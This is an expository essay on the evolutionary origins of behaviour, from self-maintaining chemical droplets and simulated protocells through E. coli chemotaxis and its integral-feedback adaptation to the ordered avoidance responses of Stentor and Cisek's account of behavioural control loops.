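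One mechanism of this kind can deal with many conditions at once. Suppose that food to the left of a spot would double the rate at which the spot rebuilds itself, but a poison there would cut that rate by 60%. Together they would reduce the rate to 80% of its normal value, so the spot moves right. It has no sensor for the food or the poison, and no mechanism for weighing one against the other. A system that responded only to food would have moved left. The same mechanism can respond to temperature, acidity or a substance new to the system, as long as it affects the reactions that maintain the system.

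The response also changes when the system's needs change. Egbert and colleagues argue that droplets move towards alkaline water only because their reaction runs faster there. If acid sped up the reaction instead and nothing else changed, the droplets would move towards acid. Some bacteria steer partly by their own energy supply. Biologists test for this similarly, by checking whether mutants that can no longer use a food still move towards it.

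Neither a spot nor a droplet has a dedicated regulator. The reactions that need better conditions also produce the movement towards them, so this movement is a spatial counterpart of the dynamic stability found in simple chemical networks. It could therefore have arisen before any second-order control, so internal regulation did not have to come before behaviour.

### A disc that needs two foods

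In a model from 2009, which Egbert and colleagues describe, this kind of movement does something more complicated. A simulated disc maintains itself by making a substance Z. For this it needs two intermediates, X and Y, which it makes from two foods, R1 and R2:

X + R1 → X + Y

Y + R2 → Y + X

X + Y ↔ 2Z

X and Y each catalyse the production of the other. All three substances decay, so the disc has to keep replacing them. The foods diffuse from different places. The disc's only rule is to move towards whichever of its sides is making Z faster.

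A disc that stayed beside R1 could make Y for a while, but its X would soon decay or go into Z, and without X it could no longer make Y. Beside R2, it would run out of Y in the same way.

Suppose the disc is near R1 and contains 100 units of Y and 10 of X. The rate at which it makes Z depends on the two amounts multiplied together, which is 1,000. Another 10 units of Y would raise this to 1,100, but another 10 of X would raise it to 2,000. The side facing R2 receives slightly more of the food from R2, which the plentiful Y turns into X. That side therefore makes Z faster, and the disc moves towards R2. As it gets closer, X builds up and Y declines, until extra Y would speed up the production of Z more than extra X would, and the disc turns back towards R1. It keeps moving back and forth between R1 and R2, neither of which could sustain it alone.

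The disc would also turn round if something destroyed most of its Y while it was heading for R2, because R1 is the source of Y. (According to the 2023 paper, a loss of X would have this effect, but by the reactions it prints, losing X would make the disc even more likely to continue to R2.) If X ran out completely, R1 would be useless, since only X can turn R1 into Y. The disc could still recover if some Y lasted until it reached R2, or if some Z split back into X and Y. Once X, Y and Z were all gone, no amount of food would restart it.

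The model includes no memory or map, although an observer might think the disc remembers where its foods are and decides which to visit. Without a memory or map, the disc can head for a food only if some of that food has diffused far enough to reach it.

### Responding to a new food

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates cells whose movement is based on that of bacteria. Each cell either runs in a straight line or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction without moving it anywhere. Inside the cell, a catalyst decays but also makes more of itself from two resources, one supplying material and the other energy. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A cell with plenty of both resources therefore tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a cell short of either wanders at random until it reaches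 a better place.

When the team spread 100 of these simulated cells evenly over a square, the cells gathered where the resources were concentrated. In another run, with two kinds of food in different corners, cells collected at both. Halfway through, the team added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one of the foods, and the cells drifted away from that corner but stayed at the other. In a third run, cells moved away from a poison. Bacteria show all three patterns, and the simulated cells produced them without a sensor for any of the substances.

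This way of moving has a drawback. With a second food spread evenly across the whole square at half the peak concentration of the first, most cells no longer gathered at the richer patch, because they had enough food to keep tumbling wherever they were.

In the most interesting run for early evolution, whether a substance attracted a cell depended on what the cell had already taken in. The food was on the right of the square, and the cells could not use it without another compound, which was available only in a strip on the left. At first they wandered past the food without responding to it. Some happened to cross the strip and took up the compound, and from then on they stayed near the food once they came across it.

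In *Behavioral metabolution* (2011), the same researchers modelled cells that encountered a compound that opened up a new series of reactions inside them. They argue that such a cell tests the compound's value immediately, and that its behaviour makes a useful new pathway more likely to last. Suppose instead that attraction to a new food required a special sensor, and that the enzyme for using the food and the sensor for finding it each arose independently in one cell in a million. Only one cell in a trillion would acquire both at once. A cell that steers by its own metabolism needs only the enzyme. The real advantage is smaller, because an enzyme can be useful to a cell that finds the food by accident, and that cell's descendants could evolve the sensor later.

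The 2010 model shows that metabolism can steer a cell, but its assumptions make steering easy. It used hand-picked reaction rates, movement that took no energy, and food that the cells never depleted. The cells could also run and tumble from the start, which in real bacteria requires an elaborate rotating motor. Spots and droplets are cruder, but they are better evidence that movement could have come early, because they move without such machinery.

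### Whether movement helps the system last

An oil droplet in water is stable without doing anything, and the droplets in the 2009 experiment stayed the same size throughout. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, accepts this and identifies the precarious system as the surface reaction, the flow it causes and the resulting movement, which support one another and stop without a supply of energy. That is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the comparison with life. A bacterium rebuilds its own parts, whereas the droplet's movement helps sustain a reaction that makes neither the oil nor the fuel.

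A more serious problem is that moving made the droplet in Egbert's simulation run out of fuel sooner. The droplet had a fixed supply of fuel and moved towards more alkaline water, as droplets do in the laboratory. It stopped after about 15 time units, when its fuel ran out. When Egbert held the droplet in place, where the water was less alkaline, the reaction ran more slowly and lasted longer, but made the same total amount of product. For example, a droplet with 100 units of fuel lasts 20 minutes if it uses 5 units a minute, but only 10 minutes if it moves to a place where it uses 10.

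Egbert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that droplets carrying their own fuel can move to postpone the point at which their surface chemistry runs down. The earlier simulation suggests that they reach that point sooner. "Self-preserving" therefore seems to be the wrong description of the 2007 droplets, although the reaction does create conditions in which it runs faster.

The case that a model droplet's behaviour follows its needs is much stronger when the droplet can refuel. Egbert added fuel to the simulated water, most concentrated 3 mm from the most alkaline point. A droplet free to move now swung back and forth and came to rest between the two points, where it reacted faster than one held in place. When it absorbed fuel more slowly, it settled nearer to the fuel. When it absorbed fuel very quickly, it went to the most alkaline point instead. These changes are good evidence because the rule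 for its movement stayed the same. Refuelling is also physically realistic, since the droplets in the 2009 experiment took their fuel from the water.

Even then, the droplet responded only to local conditions. In those runs, the concentrations in the water stayed fixed. When Egbert let the droplet use up the chemicals around it, the droplet travelled between the two areas for a time and then trapped itself. It was low on fuel and had to cross water it had already depleted to get back to more. The spot that spiralled into its own waste failed for a similar reason.

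Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that viability-based behaviour responds only to immediate conditions and can hasten a system's destruction. A spot would move into a rich patch of food even if lightning were about to strike there. They reply that the behaviour makes survival more likely without guaranteeing it. Whether it does depends on the surroundings, because the system follows the current speed of its reaction as a proxy for survival. A faster reaction usually goes with longer survival where food keeps arriving, but it makes the food run out sooner where the supply is fixed.

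In their 2023 paper, Egbert and colleagues argue that the mechanism is so simple that something similar probably existed before the first cells, though they don't claim that spots, droplets or any other known system of this kind did. The droplets fuelled by the hydrogen cyanide mixture make this more believable. But many simple things must have existed on the early Earth without becoming ancestors of anything. To lead to life, a moving system would also have needed a way to pass on improvements, and a spot that either has a tail or lacks one can't pass on much. Egbert and colleagues speculate that such systems became better at evolving over time, but they don't show how. It is easier to accept their weaker claim that, whatever came first, this kind of movement could have helped early cells survive changes in their surroundings or their own chemistry.

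*The Chemical Origin of Behavior is Rooted in Abiogenesis* (2012) proposes an alternative closer to the usual order. It suggests that behaviour began when RNA molecules folded into different shapes in different conditions, and that selection acted on this ability. Such molecules would have had inheritance from the start, but this route could not have begun before RNA copying, which spots and droplets do not need.

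### Laboratory work since 2021

To settle whether movement can help a real chemical system maintain itself, researchers would need one that makes its own parts and moves as a result. *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion* (2021) describes a system that comes close, in which an oily substance reacts with one dissolved in water to produce a lipid, a molecule of the kind found in membranes. The lipid gathers into tiny clusters that bring the two ingredients together, so lipid forms faster as more of it accumulates. As lipid built up, droplets of another oil in the mixture began to move, which sped up lipid production further. However, faster production is not the same as longer survival, as Egbert's droplets showed.

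Other recent systems move towards chemicals they do not depend on for upkeep. OIST's *Synthetic droplets cause a stir in the primordial soup* describes 2024 work on droplets containing an enzyme that breaks down urea into ammonia. The ammonia made the water around each droplet more alkaline. Differences in surface tension determined the droplets' direction, and they moved towards one another even though they would then be drawing on the same urea. Simulated spots, by contrast, keep apart because each depletes the other's food.

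In *The minimal chemotactic cell* (2025), Borges-Fernandes, Apriceno and colleagues made a system more like a protocell by enclosing an enzyme in a lipid vesicle and adding a small number of pores to the membrane. A single vesicle could then propel itself towards a higher concentration of the substance its enzyme acts on. In one version the enzyme was glucose oxidase, which breaks down glucose. This is strong evidence that a cell-like compartment can follow a chemical gradient with very few parts and no genes of its own, although the team had to supply a ready-made enzyme and pore protein.

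A vesicle propelled by glucose oxidase is weaker evidence for viability-based behaviour. The enzyme doesn't make or repair the membrane, so reaching more glucose doesn't help the vesicle maintain itself. If an enzyme inside such a vesicle also supplied material for the membrane, researchers could test whether vesicles that were free to move lasted longer than ones held in place. They could then add a poison that blocked membrane production but left the propulsion intact. Vesicles would avoid the poison if they steered by how well they were maintaining their membranes, but not if they steered only by the enzyme's fuel.

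In *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013), however, simulated cells that responded only to their own metabolism could not prolong their survival in some situations, and cells that responded only to their surroundings failed in others. Simply switching between the two responses could be enough to combine them effectively. A cell that responds to a poison only after its metabolism slows may already be damaged, while a sensor for that poison could let the cell turn away earlier. The sensor would be useful only if the signal it detected was a reliable guide to what the cell needed.

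## How bacteria came to steer by signals from outside

*Escherichia coli* steers mainly with sensors of this kind. Receptor proteins in its membrane bind particular chemicals in the water, and what they bind affects how the cell swims. Biologists use the term chemotaxis for movement guided by chemicals.

The cell swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. While the motors turn counter-clockwise, the filaments push the cell forward in a run. When some motors switch to clockwise, the filaments fly apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published the tracks of single swimming cells. One track, which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, lasts 29.5 seconds and includes 26 runs, at an average speed of 21 micrometres per second.

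As long as conditions stay the same, a run is equally likely to end at any moment. Runs last longer while conditions are improving, so the cell moves towards food without aiming its turns. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last on average 1.4 seconds up a gradient and 1 second down. An upward run gains 28 micrometres and a downward run loses 20. Each pair gains 8 micrometres in about 2.6 seconds, including the tumbles, so the cell climbs at roughly 3 micrometres per second.

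According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, bacteria compare concentrations over time as they swim, because they are too small to measure a gradient by comparing two points on their surface. If the concentration rises by 1% every 20 micrometres, the two ends of a cell 2 micrometres long differ by only 0.1%, but a one-second run changes the concentration around the whole cell by 1%. To use that change, the cell needs some trace of the concentration a moment earlier.

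### Receptors, signals and a short memory

The receptors are attached to an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it picks up phosphate groups and passes them to a small protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries a phosphate and the cell tumbles less often. *Diverse domain architectures of CheA histidine kinase* adds that another protein, CheZ, ends the signal by removing the phosphate from CheY. This is second-order control because CheY adjusts the motors but does not itself propel the cell.

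The cell also adapts to the background concentration. If the attractant suddenly increases everywhere, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to its earlier rate, although the attractant is still there. Without adaptation, the cell would tumble at one rate in rich water and another in poor water, whichever way it was heading. Once a high concentration had silenced the receptors, a further rise would have no effect. Adaptation lets *E. coli* sense gradients at background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000.

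Adaptation depends on methyl groups, each made of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms, attached to the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds these groups and the enzyme CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more active CheA becomes. Both enzymes act more slowly than the signal travels from receptor to motor, so the number of methyl groups reflects recent conditions rather than current ones, which determine how much attractant is on the receptors.

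A simple model shows how this works. Let *a* be the signalling activity, *m* the effect of methylation and *L* the effect of the attractant:

*a* = *m* − *L*

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*∗ − *a*)

Here *a*∗ is the set point, and *k* determines how fast methylation responds. Suppose *a*∗ is 1, *k* is 0.5 per second, and the cell has settled in water where *L* is 2, so *m* is 3. Then *L* jumps to 2.6 and stays there.

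| Time | *L* | *m* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 2.0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Just after | 2.6 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 second later | 2.6 | 3.24 | 0.64 |
| 2 seconds later | 2.6 | 3.38 | 0.78 |
| 5 seconds later | 2.6 | 3.55 | 0.95 |
| 10 seconds later | 2.6 | 3.60 | 1.00 |

The activity falls at once and then recovers, because *m* rises by 0.6, the same amount as *L*. No part of the cell has to calculate this amount, because methylation keeps rising while the activity is below 1 and can settle only when it returns to 1. In effect, *m* is a running total, or integral, of past departures from the set point, which is why engineers call this integral feedback.

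A thermostat that adds heat in proportion to the current shortfall never quite brings a room back to its set temperature on a cold night. If methylation responded the same way, with nine units of correction per unit of shortfall, a jump of 0.6 in *L* would leave the activity permanently 0.06 too low, and a jump of 6 would leave it 0.6 too low. With integral feedback, the permanent error is zero in both cases.

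The model also shows in what sense methylation is a memory. Solving the two equations gives

*a* = *a*∗ − (*L* − *L*avg)

where *L*avg is an average of *L* over the past that gives less weight to earlier moments. With *k* at 0.5 per second, the weight halves every 1.4 seconds. The activity therefore depends on the difference between the present and the recent past. If the cell swims up a gradient and *L* rises by 0.1 per second, the average lags 0.2 behind and the activity settles at 0.8, which makes tumbles rarer. If *L* falls at the same rate, the activity settles at 1.2.

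A longer memory would make the signal stronger. Halving *k* would double the lag and therefore the change in activity, and averaging over a longer time would smooth out more of the random variation in how many molecules reach the receptors. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* argues that the best performance requires some smoothing of this kind. But collisions with water molecules gradually turn a swimming cell off course, typically by about 29° in one second and 90° in ten, so a comparison with conditions ten seconds ago provides little information about whether the cell's present heading is good.

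The model is too simple to handle large increases in attractant. A jump of 2 in *L* would make the activity −1, which is impossible. In a real cell, a large dose of attractant stops the signal altogether, and CheR, which works at a limited speed, can take minutes to rebuild it. *L* also differs from the raw concentration. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* describes the response of *E. coli* as proportional to the fractional gradient, so a rise from 100 to 110 units has about the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11.

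### Why the adaptation is so exact

Nothing in the cell needs to store *a*∗. Suppose CheR adds 10 methyl groups per second whatever the conditions, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate that would be 30 per second if all receptors were active. Gains and losses balance when a third of the receptors are active. Attractant affects neither figure, so they balance at the same activity whatever its concentration. If CheB also removed methyl groups from inactive receptors at the same rate, gains and losses would balance at a fixed number of methyl groups, and adding attractant would reduce activity permanently.

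Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that CheB acts only on active receptors. Earlier models also produced adaptation, but only if the reaction rates had exactly the right values. Such adaptation would be fragile, because a cell contains few copies of some of the proteins involved, and their numbers vary by chance from cell to cell. Barkai and Leibler simulated a detailed version of the network and altered it at random thousands of times. When they doubled or halved every rate and protein concentration, more than 80% of the altered networks still came within 15% of perfect adaptation.

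The time the network took to adapt and the activity to which it returned were not robust in this way, and both varied widely. This matched the earlier observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in how often they tumble and how long they take to adapt, yet all of them adapt.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the idea in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*. They engineered *E. coli* so that the inducer IPTG controlled how much CheR the cells made, then filmed the cells before and after adding a large dose of attractant. In the figures that Biocircuits took from their graphs, CheR ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 times the normal amount. As CheR increased over that range, adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute, and the usual tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. But the ratio between the tumbling rates before the dose and after adaptation stayed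 between 0.82 and 1.16, with no clear trend.

The simple model accounts for the change in tumbling rate. Doubling CheR in the example above would add 20 methyl groups per second instead of 10, so the balance would move from one-third of the receptors active to two-thirds. The cell would tumble more often but would still return to its own usual rate after a disturbance. More CheR also restores a silenced signal sooner. The experiment didn't directly show that CheB ignores inactive receptors, but its results would be very hard to reconcile with a mechanism that required a precise amount of CheR.

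Barkai and Leibler had described their mechanism as a feedback system without identifying the type of control. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that integral feedback is built into the structure of the model. Linking the model to a general result in engineering, they also argued that any system which adapts perfectly, and keeps doing so when its components vary, must contain integral feedback in some form.

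*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. The measurements by Alon and colleagues, which scatter by up to 18% on either side of perfection, are too imprecise to distinguish the two. Near-perfect adaptation helps explain how the mechanism could have evolved. Suppose *m* also leaks away at 1% of *k* per unit of *m*. About 1% of any change in the attractant's effect would then remain uncorrected, so the jump of 0.6 would leave an error of 0.006. An early version with a larger leak would have worked less well but would still have been useful, and selection could have reduced the leak gradually.

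### Attractants that are not food, and food that does not attract

This feedback keeps the signalling activity steady, but that activity does not feed the cell. Whether the cell benefits depends on which chemicals its receptors bind. In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria detected the energy they obtained from an attractant, or some product of digesting it. Julius Adler of the University of Wisconsin tested this idea and published the results in 1969.

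Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical and put the open end into a drop of water containing *E. coli*. The chemical diffused out, and bacteria attracted to it swam in. After an hour Adler washed the outside of the tube, spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day.

Several foods had little or no effect. *E. coli* can live on glycerol as its only source of carbon and energy, but glycerol did not attract it. Serine attracted it strongly, but pyruvate did not attract it at all, even though the cell turns serine into pyruvate and readily gets energy from pyruvate. If the cell were detecting the products of serine or the energy from it, pyruvate should have attracted it too. Pyruvate wasn't disabling the cells, because they still responded to attractants when it was present.

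Adler then tested two mutant strains that could not digest galactose. One lacked all three enzymes needed to digest it, and the other lacked the genes for those enzymes. Both still swam strongly towards galactose, which Adler had purified to remove traces of glucose. Other mutants digested a chemical normally but failed to swim towards it. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves, with at least five receptors.

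Adler's earlier work with John Armstrong and Margaret Dahl had shown that the receptors share later steps in the response. To find mutants that could swim but not steer, the team let bacteria spread outwards on a soft plate, moved those left at the centre to a new plate, and repeated this ten times. They isolated 40 mutants that swam well but did not form the rings that normal cells form as they follow their food. The mutant they studied most closely grew at a normal rate but responded to none of the attractants they tried. Since a single mutation was unlikely to have destroyed every receptor, Adler suggested that the fault lay between the receptors and the flagella.

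A cell that swims towards galactose it cannot digest is following a proxy, a signal that usually accompanies what it needs. Its steering works correctly. The receptors bind galactose, CheA becomes less active, and methylation returns CheA's activity to its set point. But none of these parts responds to whether the cell gains anything from the galactose. Similarly, IPTG switches on the lac operon even though the cell cannot digest IPTG.

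The mutants came from a laboratory, however, and the proxy works well for ordinary cells. The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* describes a common test in which bacteria grow in a soft gel that contains serine and aspartate. They eat the serine first, which leaves more of it further out, and many of them follow it outwards in a ring. A second ring forms behind as other cells eat the aspartate and follow that. Both chemicals are food as well as attractants. Selection could favour a serine receptor, even if the cell had no way to check that it was eating the serine, because cells that followed serine usually got to eat it.

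### Bacteria that steer by their own energy

Adler's results do not apply to all bacteria. Poole, Smith and Armitage, in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, compared the bacterium's responses to the amino acid alanine and a close chemical relative, 2-aminoisobutyrate. Both enter the cell through the same transport system, but it can metabolise only alanine. The cell swam towards alanine and did not respond to 2-aminoisobutyrate. Chemicals with quite different structures interfered with the response to alanine, which suggests that the cell detects something it makes from all of them.

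The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* relies even more clearly on its internal state. In 2000 Gladys Alexandre and colleagues reported that most of its responses to chemicals depended on metabolising those chemicals and on a working electron transport system, the series of reactions through which it captures energy. Steering by changes in the cell's own energy supply is called energy taxis. Adler had rejected this kind of explanation for *E. coli*, but it turned out to be largely right for *Azospirillum*.

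Egbert and colleagues point out that the method can differ between attractants as well as between species, and that some species use both. *E. coli* does. Besides the receptors Adler studied, it has one called Aer, which detects changes in the electron transport system and is connected to the same CheA. Combining the two methods therefore required a new receptor but no new pathway to the motors. In Barkai and Leibler's model, the network responds and adapts to anything that changes its activity.

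Receptors for outside chemicals let a cell respond faster than it could by sensing its own energy level. A cell that steers by its energy level has to take in food and process it before that level changes. If that took three seconds, a cell that tumbled about once a second would already have changed direction about three times, and might prolong a run in the wrong direction. Receptors can also work at very low concentrations. Adler found that *E. coli* responded to glucose at about 4 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, or roughly 240 molecules per cubic micrometre, and thought the true limit was lower because the cells were using up the glucose.

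Energy taxis lets a cell follow any food it can use, whereas a receptor detects only the few substances that bind to it, which is how *E. coli* can miss a source of glycerol. But once a cell that steers by energy has plenty of energy, more food may make little difference to it, and it may fail to move on to a richer place, like the simulated cells that steered by their own metabolism.

The two methods are open to different errors. Harmless imitations of food can mislead a receptor but not an energy sensor. An energy sensor can mislead the cell when a place supplies plenty of energy but lacks nitrogen, which the cell needs to build proteins. The place may also contain a poison such as penicillin, which blocks construction of the cell wall and need not reduce the energy supply until the damage is severe. Energy is therefore also a proxy, as reaction speed was for the droplets. It is closer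 to what the cell needs than the presence of galactose is, because it depends on whether the cell can use what it has found.

A cell that sensed both outside chemicals and its own energy level would be harder to mislead. It could set off towards a promising chemical immediately, and if the chemical turned out to be worthless, a drop in energy could make it tumble more. The benefit would depend on the relative strength of the two signals, since a strong response to galactose could still outweigh a slight fall in energy.

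### An older system for regulating genes

CheA and CheY resemble the parts of the two-component system, a simpler arrangement that is widespread in bacteria. Its first component is a sensor, usually in the membrane, that picks up a phosphate group when it detects a signal. The sensor passes the phosphate to the second component, the response regulator, which in most cases then binds to DNA and switches genes on or off. CheA handles phosphate as the sensor does, and CheY is a response regulator that acts on a motor instead of DNA.

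In *Origins and diversification of a complex signal transduction system in prokaryotes* (2010), Kristin Wuichet and Igor Zhulin compared the genomes of many bacteria and archaea and concluded that chemotaxis systems evolved from two-component systems that regulate genes. Their best evidence was a set of systems in living microbes that are intermediate between the two. They found chemotaxis systems in most of the species they examined and sorted these systems into more than a dozen classes.

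Later reviews accept this origin and suggest why the new arrangement succeeded. Chemotaxis uses separate proteins to detect the signal and handle the phosphate, whereas a single protein does both in an ordinary two-component system. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* argues that this separation makes it easier for bacteria to adapt to new surroundings, because a lineage can gain or lose a receptor without disturbing the rest of the pathway. A new receptor can use the existing CheA, CheY and motors, and the same methylation enzymes can adjust it.

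Ortega, Yang and colleagues (2020) reconstructed a more recent part of this history in *Repurposing a chemosensory macromolecular machine*. They found that the steering system of *E. coli* combines parts of two older systems, F6 and F7. Many related bacteria, including the one that causes cholera, still have both. F6 controls the flagella in the species whose steering has been studied. The purpose of F7 is uncertain, and it has a different kind of receptor, with no sensing part outside the membrane. F7 structures appeared in about a third of cholera bacteria once a culture had run short of food, which would fit a role in coping with stress.

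In the lineage that led to *E. coli*, F7 acquired a receptor that sensed signals outside the cell, like those of F6. It also began to use F6's CheY and CheZ, which already worked with the motor. Ortega and colleagues compared CheY proteins from before and after this switch and found ten consistent differences, eight of them where CheY touches CheA. The rest of F6 then disappeared. Some living bacteria have arrangements that match the intermediate steps, so this sequence is better supported than most in the early history of control. It shows that evolution could give an existing signalling system a new input and a new output.

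These comparisons support the view that cells regulated genes before they steered in the way *E. coli* does. Some systems are simpler than the two-component kind. The lac repressor, for example, is one protein that both binds the signal and controls the genes, and most sensing in bacteria and archaea seems to rely on single proteins of this general type. A plausible order is therefore a single sensing protein, then a sensor and a separate regulator, and finally the larger chemotaxis system. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) reaches a similar order on theoretical grounds, placing the control of internal conditions before systems that link perception to action. The proposal concerns levels of organisation, however, and adds no evidence about dates.

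The claim that internal regulation came before all behaviour needs further evidence, because some regulated genes affect behaviour, such as those for flagella or for sticking to a surface. The ancestral two-component system could have helped to control behaviour, though more slowly, by determining whether a cell built the equipment to swim at all. We can't yet tell from genome comparisons which genes it regulated.

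The comparisons may also begin too late. *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria* cites an analysis concluding that two-component systems arose in bacteria and reached archaea through gene transfer between lineages. If so, these systems are younger than LUCA and can't show what the first regulators did. The same paper suggests that the sensor half could already have existed in LUCA, because it is one of the main types of signalling protein in archaea. Even then, the comparisons would miss the whole period before LUCA, when cells or protocells may have moved simply because their metabolism ran faster on one side. Such movement needs no receptor and no CheY, so researchers would have no gene for it to trace.

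## From separate responses to one coordinated organism

A cell that steers only by its own metabolism has little trouble with competing needs. The simulated disc that needed two foods, for example, went back and forth between them. But a predator has no effect on a cell's metabolism until it attacks. To get away in time, the cell needs a separate response to some earlier sign of danger, and separate responses can conflict, as when a cell that feeds while anchored to one spot has to swim away.

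Averaging the responses to two stimuli works for escape but not for approach, as Cisek argued in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019). Suppose an animal has food 40° to its left and 40° to its right. The average of the two directions is straight ahead, where there is no food, so the animal has to pick one side and ignore the other. If there is a predator in each place instead, the directions away from them average to straight back, which takes the animal away from both.

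### The ordered responses of *Stentor*

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds and is visible to the naked eye. It anchors its narrow end and feeds by beating the cilia (tiny hairs) around its wide end, which draws water towards its mouth. When disturbed, it can contract into a ball, but then it can't feed. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that the cell should therefore contract only if the threat is real, and that a disturbance in the water doesn't reliably indicate a real threat.

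In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted an irritating powder at the single-celled *Stentor roeseli* and reported a sequence of responses. According to Science News, the cell first bent away, then used its cilia to push water out of its mouth, then contracted, and finally let go and floated off. A fixed reaction wouldn't explain why the same irritant made a cell bend at first and leave later. This was a problem for the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who held that simple organisms are driven by tropisms, movements forced on them by light, chemicals or gravity acting unevenly on the body.

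Two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, tried to repeat Jennings's work in 1967 and failed. They couldn't obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, which prefers to swim freely and swam off whenever they applied the powder. Their result discredited Jennings's account for decades.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the species Jennings had studied. His powder rarely had any effect, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. They filmed 70 cells. Few went through the whole sequence, and many skipped or repeated steps, but the responses followed a clear order. Of the 44 cells that contracted and also showed a milder response, 40 showed the milder response first. Forty-four cells detached, all of them after contracting.

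Dexter and colleagues suggest that this order keeps a cell from leaving a good feeding site unnecessarily. Suppose a cell loses 1 unit of food by bending, 10 by contracting and 100 by moving to a new site, and that bending and contracting each end the disturbance half the time. A cell that responds in that order loses 1 + 10/2 + 100/4 = 31 units on average, while one that leaves at once loses 100. The order works poorly if the disturbance is a predator that strikes while the cell is still bending.

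A cell needs some trace of what has already happened to escalate its response to an unchanging irritant. The experiment doesn't quite establish that *S. roeseli* has one because, as Dexter and colleagues acknowledge, azide could have built up over several pulses. A growing dose might produce growing responses even in a cell with no memory. The team also gave each pulse when the cell seemed to have settled, instead of on a fixed schedule.

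Their most surprising claim is that, in the last step, each cell decides whether to detach as if by tossing a fair coin after each contraction. Among the cells that detached, the share still attached roughly halved with each contraction. But this calculation leaves out the 26 cells that never detached on film. One of those contracted 20 times after a single pulse, which would happen about once in a million tries with a fair coin. The sequences for all 70 cells include about 170 contractions and 44 detachments, so only about a quarter of contractions led to detachment. The cells may instead have differed in how readily they left.

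More recent work has concentrated on *S. coeruleus*, which gradually stops contracting when a disturbance proves harmless. This habituation shifts the balance between defence and feeding according to experience. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) describes how a device jolted the cells once a minute until they stopped responding. Drugs that block the production of new proteins made the cells learn faster, although the researchers had expected them to prevent learning. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor*, infer that calcium and phosphate tags alter touch receptors the cell already has, and that the cell needs new proteins to forget. This alteration is a little like the methylation of receptors in *E. coli*. When a habituated cell divided, its daughters were habituated too.

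*Stentor* may also be able to learn that one event predicts another. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports on experiments in which Samuel Gershman's group gave cells a weak tap followed a second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After the first ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, though this response faded as the pairs continued. According to *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, an older experiment in which *Stentor* appeared to link light with electric shocks was called into question because the experimenter had not tested cells that received shocks alone. Shocks might make a cell more sensitive to everything, and strong taps could do the same. The Gershman group's result is therefore convincing only if cells that receive the same taps unpaired respond less. The article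 doesn't report whether the group made that comparison.

Farnsworth treats *Stentor* as the standard example of action selection, the stage in his scheme that follows simple links between perception and action. The cell can respond to one stimulus in several ways, and something inside it determines which response occurs. The mechanism is still unclear, but Dexter and colleagues suspect it involves the membrane, which carries electrical pulses similar to those in nerve cells, and the layer of protein fibres beneath it.

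### Behaviour as an extension of metabolic control

Cisek, a neuroscientist, proposes that behaviour does the same job as metabolic control but through a longer feedback loop. A cell can correct some shortages with reactions inside its membrane. If it lacks something it can't make, the loop has to pass through the environment. The shortage leads to movement, movement leads to food, and food removes the shortage. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) describes three such loops in animals. In each, the action tends to remove the condition that triggered it.

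| Condition | Action | How the action removes the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, food present | Feed | Hunger falls and the food runs out |
| Hungry, no food present | Search further away | The animal tends to come across food |
| Threat present | Escape | The animal gets away from the threat |

The loops need rules for resolving conflicts. Escape suppresses both feeding and searching, so a hungry animal flees first and eats later. Feeding and searching can't conflict, because feeding requires food to be present and searching requires it to be absent.

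Cisek traces the vertebrate nervous system back to these loops. Nerve cells appeared more than 700 million years ago in the outer layer of early animals. They formed two networks. One sensed chemicals and light and released hormones that set the animal's general state, and the other controlled the contractions that moved water or the body. In animals with a front and a back, the two networks merged at one end. The first network became much of the hypothalamus, which still regulates hunger and sleep in humans.

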